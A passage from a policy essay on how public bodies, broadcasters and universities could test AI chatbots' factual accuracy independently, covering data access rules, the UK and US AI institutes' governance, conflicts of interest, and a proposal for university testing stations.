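Access to public data has a better record, but an uneven one. Snurblog, Bruns's site, reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about the same share. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and platforms' arguments that the proposed research wasn't exclusively about systemic risk in the EU. The Commission eventually fined X €120 million. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that €40 million of this was for failures over researchers' access.

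In an action plan, X has since promised free access, faster screening and terms that don't forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the plan insufficient, but the Commission accepted it in July 2026 after clarifying several points (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). X has six months to carry it out, so the first results are due in January 2027, the same month that ChatGPT's obligations begin. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that the promise about scraping covers only X's terms, so X could still block scraping by technical means.

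Approval doesn't guarantee complete data either. Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, then looked for the same posts through the platforms' official research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser. Much of the missing information concerned the platforms' decisions, such as moderation labels and whether they had made a post less prominent.

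Something similar could easily happen with a chatbot. If OpenAI supplied answers without the model version or the list of pages that its search tool fetched, a researcher would again be able to count errors but not explain them. The researchers found the Instagram gap only because they had collected their own data for comparison, so a public body with official access to ChatGPT's data should also keep asking its own questions through the app.

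Platforms justified resisting researchers' requests for data by saying it was too sensitive to share with them. Bruns replies that platforms sell such data to paying customers, as do Bekavac and Palmieri, and X charged $5,000 a month for one tier. This reply is strong for public posts but much weaker for private conversations about illness or debt. DeVerna and colleagues, who want more access, accept that any rule for health conversations must specify who sees what and under which protections. Asking volunteers to donate their own chat histories avoids part of this difficulty, because they decide what to share.

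### Britain and the United States

Neither country has an equivalent right in force for chatbots. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a study. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for effects on children. The same power could probably cover internal tests of factual accuracy, but only the commission can use it. California's law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't give researchers a right to test anything.

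*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) says that social media data has become harder for researchers to get, citing Twitter's withdrawal of free academic access in 2023 and Meta's closure of its CrowdTangle tool the next year. Boutopoulou works for a taskforce that a publicly funded research programme set up to improve such access. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give researchers information. But the power is for research into online safety, and would have to be read generously to cover a chatbot telling a user she can claim her pension at 66.

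## Independence: who pays, who appoints and who decides on publication

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which cited people familiar with the matter. The institute could keep testing models under its agreements with developers, but the public would no longer see the results. Public funding had removed the conflict of interest that comes from AI companies paying for tests, but it did not protect the institute from the government that funded it.

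### Six things to check

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask whether the people who check an AI company are "neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it". The British and American institutes both pass that test. But the paper also points out that governments depend on these companies for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. It therefore makes sense to ask about the government's influence as well as the company's, and to ask about each kind of influence separately:

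| | UK AI Security Institute | US institute (CAISSI) | BBC and its partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Cabinet Office | Congress and the Commerce Department | Mostly licence fees and taxes, at levels that governments set |
| Appointments | Government | Government; no permanent head since July 2026 | Broadcasters choose who runs the test |
| Choice of subject | Institute, within a remit from ministers | Institute, within a remit from the White House and Commerce Department | Broadcasters |
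| Access | Companies grant it voluntarily | Companies grant it voluntarily | Anyone can open an account |
| Publication | Unclear, because the detailed terms with developers aren't public | The administration, which reportedly halted it | Broadcasters |
| Ties to AI companies | Senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Its first head of AI safety had worked at OpenAI | They compete with AI companies and may sell them content |

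Staff ties to developers are the hardest to judge. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She used to work at OpenAI, so she links a developer, the body that tests it and the ministers who make policy on it. But few people know how to test these systems, and an institute that refused to hire from the companies would probably do worse tests. Unsold shares would arguably be a greater concern than a past job, and they are also easier to deal with, because the institute can require staff to declare and sell them. It can also keep people off tests of a former employer for a year or two.

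Governments have their own interests because they promote and buy AI as well as test it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced new evaluations by the institute and wider use of advanced AI in the government's own cyber defences, and expressed the hope that the technology would "drive good growth". *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the US government pledged the money in July 2026, while overall federal research funding was due to fall. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that a few weeks later technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, and that the safety measures under discussion were secret.

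A government that buys a chatbot has good reason to want honest tests of it but less reason to want them published, since a bad result would embarrass the officials who signed the contract.

### New names and narrower tasks

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They argued that the institute should protect national security and leave contested social questions to others. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research charity, objected that ministers had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope, although biased systems were already affecting people. The institute's later trials of political knowledge and persuasion measured accuracy, so the new remit allowed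 the institute to study accuracy but did not require it to.

The American change, in June 2025, was more openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It justified this on free speech grounds. It wanted AI that reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas", and saw "misinformation" as a label officials had used against opinions they disliked.

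That concern has some basis, because a state would struggle to draw up a fair list of political falsehoods. The usual objection to deleting the word is that companies using the framework would have less reason to measure whether their products mislead people. For a question about pensions, though, the deletion may have little practical effect. NIST's 2024 companion guide on generative AI lists "confabulation", meaning false content that a system states confidently, as a separate risk from damage to the information environment. Telling the woman in Leeds that her pension age is 66 would count as confabulation.

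The administration also applied its principle selectively. Two months after the Action Plan, the renamed centre published its evaluation of how often DeepSeek's models repeat misleading Chinese government narratives, so the government was still willing to test models for false claims made by a rival state.

In 2026 the centre lost much of what independence it had. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a director whom the government hired and fired within days in April. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will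 now alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs the money, because its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's.

More money wouldn't settle who decides on publication. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). After a freedom of information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, then declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a report on how well a model finds software flaws could help an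 attacker. Those reasons don't apply to a model's error rate on pension questions, so a body that tests both should have separate publication rules for them.

### Whether voluntary access softens findings

A body that needs a company's permission may hesitate to embarrass it. The British institute depends on such permission, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gives the official reason, which was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) includes the blunter explanation "Because they're American companies".

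The US administration reversed the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take early access for granted.

This episode is poor evidence of softening, because the threat came from a foreign government, not from a company unhappy with a report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but no public evidence seems to link either refusal to an unwelcome finding.

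The institutes' publications give mixed evidence on whether fear of losing access to models influences what they publish. In May 2024 the British institute published test results for five models under colour names instead of their real ones, so readers learned that some had weak safeguards but not which. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. An institute anxious to please companies is unlikely to have published that finding, although criticising every company at once is safer than singling one out. The American centre's best-known critical reports since its renaming have been about Chinese models, which anyone can download and test without permission. Fear of losing access would explain that choice, but so would the Action Plan's instruction to evaluate Chinese models.

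Softening is hard to prove because a sentence deleted from a draft leaves no public trace. An institute could make it visible by publishing how many changes each company requested and how many the institute accepted. The question may soon become more pressing because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Evaluators would then see much more than they do now, so they would lose much more if a company withdrew their access.

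### The broadcasters as judges of their competitors

The BBC and its partners can test chatbots without a company's permission, so they have no special access to lose. They do have a commercial conflict of interest, because chatbots use their journalism to answer questions that would otherwise bring people to their own websites and programmes. The broadcasters want control over that use, credit for it and a prominent place in the answers. Advanced Television reports that in July 2026 the EBU asked a United Nations meeting to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in national AI rules. Coverage of the request cited the EBU's own 45% figure.

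The BBC has also used its research in a legal dispute. In June 2025, about ten days after the broadcasters had finished collecting answers for the second round, the BBC's threat to sue Perplexity for using its content became public. Its letter cited the errors found in the first round.

In the second round, Perplexity had the lowest rate of significant issues of the four assistants, even though it was the obvious target if the BBC had wanted to rig the results. This is what one would expect from the published method, in which the journalists graded the answers blind.

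Hiding the assistants' names protects against favouring one over another, but not against prejudice towards all of them, because every journalist knew that a machine had written every answer. The organisers could test for this prejudice by including some answers written by people, in the same layout, and checking whether the journalists mark those down too.

The broadcasters' interests are easier to see in the criteria than in the marks. Counting a missing link as a significant fault suits publishers more than it suits someone who only wants the right answer, and it helped to produce the EBU's headline figure of 45%. Because the EBU also published the counts behind that figure, anyone who distrusts its priorities can work out the rate of serious factual errors, which is much lower. Readers could not do this with an unpublished study, even if the organisation behind it had no stake in the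 results.

### Protecting the money and the people

Multi-year funding makes it harder for a government to punish a body for one unfavourable report. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to put the American centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A broader proposal, GAAIA, would do something similar. It would also require independent audits of AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Holten Stringer, a policy adviser at the consultancy Van Scoyoc Associates.

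Legislation would help, but authorising funding doesn't provide it, and even money that Congress has approved may not arrive. Quinn (2026), in *GAO*, reports that the US health department broke the law by not spending $78 million that Congress had provided for improving health care. The audit office could establish this only after the department had withheld the money, and by then a small testing team dependent on such funding might have lost its staff.

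Long fixed terms protect the heads of public bodies from political pressure. The head of the US Government Accountability Office serves for 15 years and the head of Britain's National Audit Office for ten. Governments can't easily remove them, and neither can serve a second term, so they don't have to please anyone to be reappointed. By contrast, the American AI centre had two directors in four months. Copying the auditors' terms would cost nothing, but it would need a law and a government willing to give up some control.

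A body's independence also depends on what else the government asks it to do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help build a domestic AI testing industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They suggest that a separate accreditation service should certify the companies. That separation is important because an institute responsible for growing an industry may be slow to report bad work by the companies in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory at the Commerce Department that would have a similar problem. It could do excellent science, but its mission would include getting more people to use the systems it tests.

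### Separating the jobs within a test

Economists at ZEW, a publicly funded research institute in Mannheim, proposed limiting conflicts of interest within a test by assigning each role to an independent organisation. *So soll risikoreiche generative KI geprüft werden* (2024) describes four roles: organisers, testers who try to make the model misbehave, validators who decide whether it did, and the developers. A foundation in the state of Baden-Württemberg funded the work.

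The proposal was designed for security tests, but it would also work well for tests of everyday accuracy. One body would write the pension questions, another would put them to the chatbots, and a third would grade the answers without knowing who had collected them. A broadcaster could still use its expertise to write questions about the news, while people with no stake in journalism graded the answers. This would require three contracts and more coordination, so a test that already takes four months to report might take six.

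ZEW also wants developers to pay for the tests. A test costs less when it finds fewer faults, so a company would have a reason to fix its model beforehand. ZEW compares this arrangement to financial auditing, but auditors have an incentive to be lenient when their clients choose and pay them.

There is good experimental evidence on this from pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For some factories, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut pollution. AI companies could fund a similar pool for evaluators, as long as they had no say in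 who got the money.

The same ZEW group has suggested that the EU offer developers fixed payments for reaching safety milestones, according to heise's *Reliability*. Payment would depend on the results of reproducible tests. That would give companies a reason to improve, but also a stronger temptation to train their models on the test questions.

### Publication, replies and a second opinion

Rosenbacke and colleagues have a useful rule that the contents of a record of a decision about AI can be kept secret, but never the fact that the record exists. A public body could apply this to its tests by listing each one on the day it starts. If it later withheld the result, it would have to give a reason and a date for reviewing that decision. If the American centre had kept such a list, outsiders would at least know which evaluations it had finished since June.

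Companies should see the findings before publication, because they sometimes spot real mistakes, such as an outdated answer key. They should have a deadline, perhaps ten working days, and no power to block any of the findings. The body would print their reply and say what it had changed. A company might use that time to correct only the answers in the report, as Google did with some of NPR's questions, and then announce that everything works. The corrections help users, but the published rate should still be the one measured before the company saw the questions.

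The easiest way to guard against a slanted result is to have a second body grade some of the same answers. Suppose the first body reports that 17% of 2,700 saved answers contain serious errors, when a fair grader would have said 25%. At five minutes each, the second body could grade 300 randomly chosen answers in about 25 hours. Its estimate would have a margin of about ±5 points, which would probably be enough to reveal the difference. Regrading wouldn't show whether the first body had chosen unusually easy questions, so the second body should occasionally write its own.

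Replication is especially convincing when the two bodies want opposite results. OpenAI and the broadcasters found similar error rates for GPT-4o. This may be a coincidence, but neither can easily dismiss the other's figure as propaganda.

Starting with its next test, an evaluation body can publish the answers and have a second assessor grade them, without a new law or a minister willing to take a political risk. Ring-fenced funding and protected appointments would do more for its independence in the long run.

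### University testing stations

In December 2026, Hollis Robbins, a literary scholar and former university dean, proposed a permanent programme in which public universities would employ scholars to test AI models in their own subjects and publish every result, including the failures (Robbins, 2026, *Toward University AI Testing Stations*). AI companies already pay academics to grade answers, but they keep the results private. Robbins argues that taxpayers would instead be paying for product comparisons that people have reason to trust. Companies that invest in accuracy should welcome this, because customers currently have trouble telling which models are accurate.

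The agricultural experiment station is the institutional model. In the nineteenth century, farmers couldn't tell whether a sack of fertiliser matched its label, so American states began paying chemists to test it. The Hatch Act of 1887 extended federal support to a station in every state. Robbins stresses that the government was paying for tests and reports, not for universities in general. The Act required each station to publish a bulletin at least every three months and send it to the newspapers in its state. A similar clause for AI would directly address the problem the American centre has had since June.

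The Act gave each state $15,000 a year, roughly half a million dollars in today's money. An AI station covering one subject would cost more, about $1 million a year at an assumed $100 an hour, including overheads. By the earlier estimates, testing one chatbot on 900 questions, with three answers to each, takes about 540 hours, including the work of two graders. Testing four chatbots four times a year would take 8,640 hours. Writing and checking the questions might add 1,800 hours in the first year, at two hours per question.

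Fifty such stations, one per state, would cost about $52 million, five times the federal centre's allocation. The old state-by-state model makes little sense here because ChatGPT, unlike soil, is much the same in Iowa and Arizona, apart from questions about state rules. Ten stations, each responsible for a subject, would cost about $10 million and could still cover voting and benefits state by state.

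Deciding who sets the standards is harder. Robbins writes that methods and standards are "yet to be determined, but this is not rocket science", which seems too optimistic. The amount of nitrogen in a fertiliser sample does not depend on anyone's opinion, yet laboratories used to get different results from the same sample, and government chemists founded an association in 1884 to agree on common methods. For a chatbot's answer about cancer treatment, there may be no such objective measure. Robbins also wants universities to correct chatbots that repeat the consensus when specialists know something newer, which makes the problem worse because oncologists can disagree about whether a newer conclusion is premature. The stations would need a rule for such disagreements, such as grading answers against published clinical guidelines and separately reporting cases where their experts disagree with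 the guidelines.

The Hatch Act made a federal official, the Commissioner of Agriculture, responsible for supplying common forms and suggesting lines of research. The obvious equivalent today is NIST, which has the technical knowledge but is under instructions to avoid certain words. The stations would do better to agree on methods among themselves, as the chemists did, with NIST as an adviser. Every year, they could all mark the same 200 answers and publish how closely their marks agreed.

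Universities would face pressure too. *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More* (Quinn, 2026) describes an administration that has cancelled research grants on ideological grounds and funded its own priorities. States can interfere too. In 1943 economists at Iowa State College published a pamphlet that compared margarine favourably with butter. The dairy industry was furious, the college withdrew the pamphlet for revision, and the head of the economics department, Theodore Schultz, left for Chicago.

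An AI company could put pressure on a university, as the dairy farmers did on Iowa State. Robbins thinks the two sides have reason to cooperate, because universities pay for AI products and companies want universities' support in disputes over data centres. But a university that had just signed a large contract with OpenAI would be in an awkward position if its own station found that ChatGPT was the worst of the four. Today's Hatch funding offers a partial answer, because states have to match the federal money, so neither government pays for everything. Giving each subject to two stations in different states would also help. This would double the cost to about $20 million, but a university that withheld a bad result would have to expect the other one to publish it.
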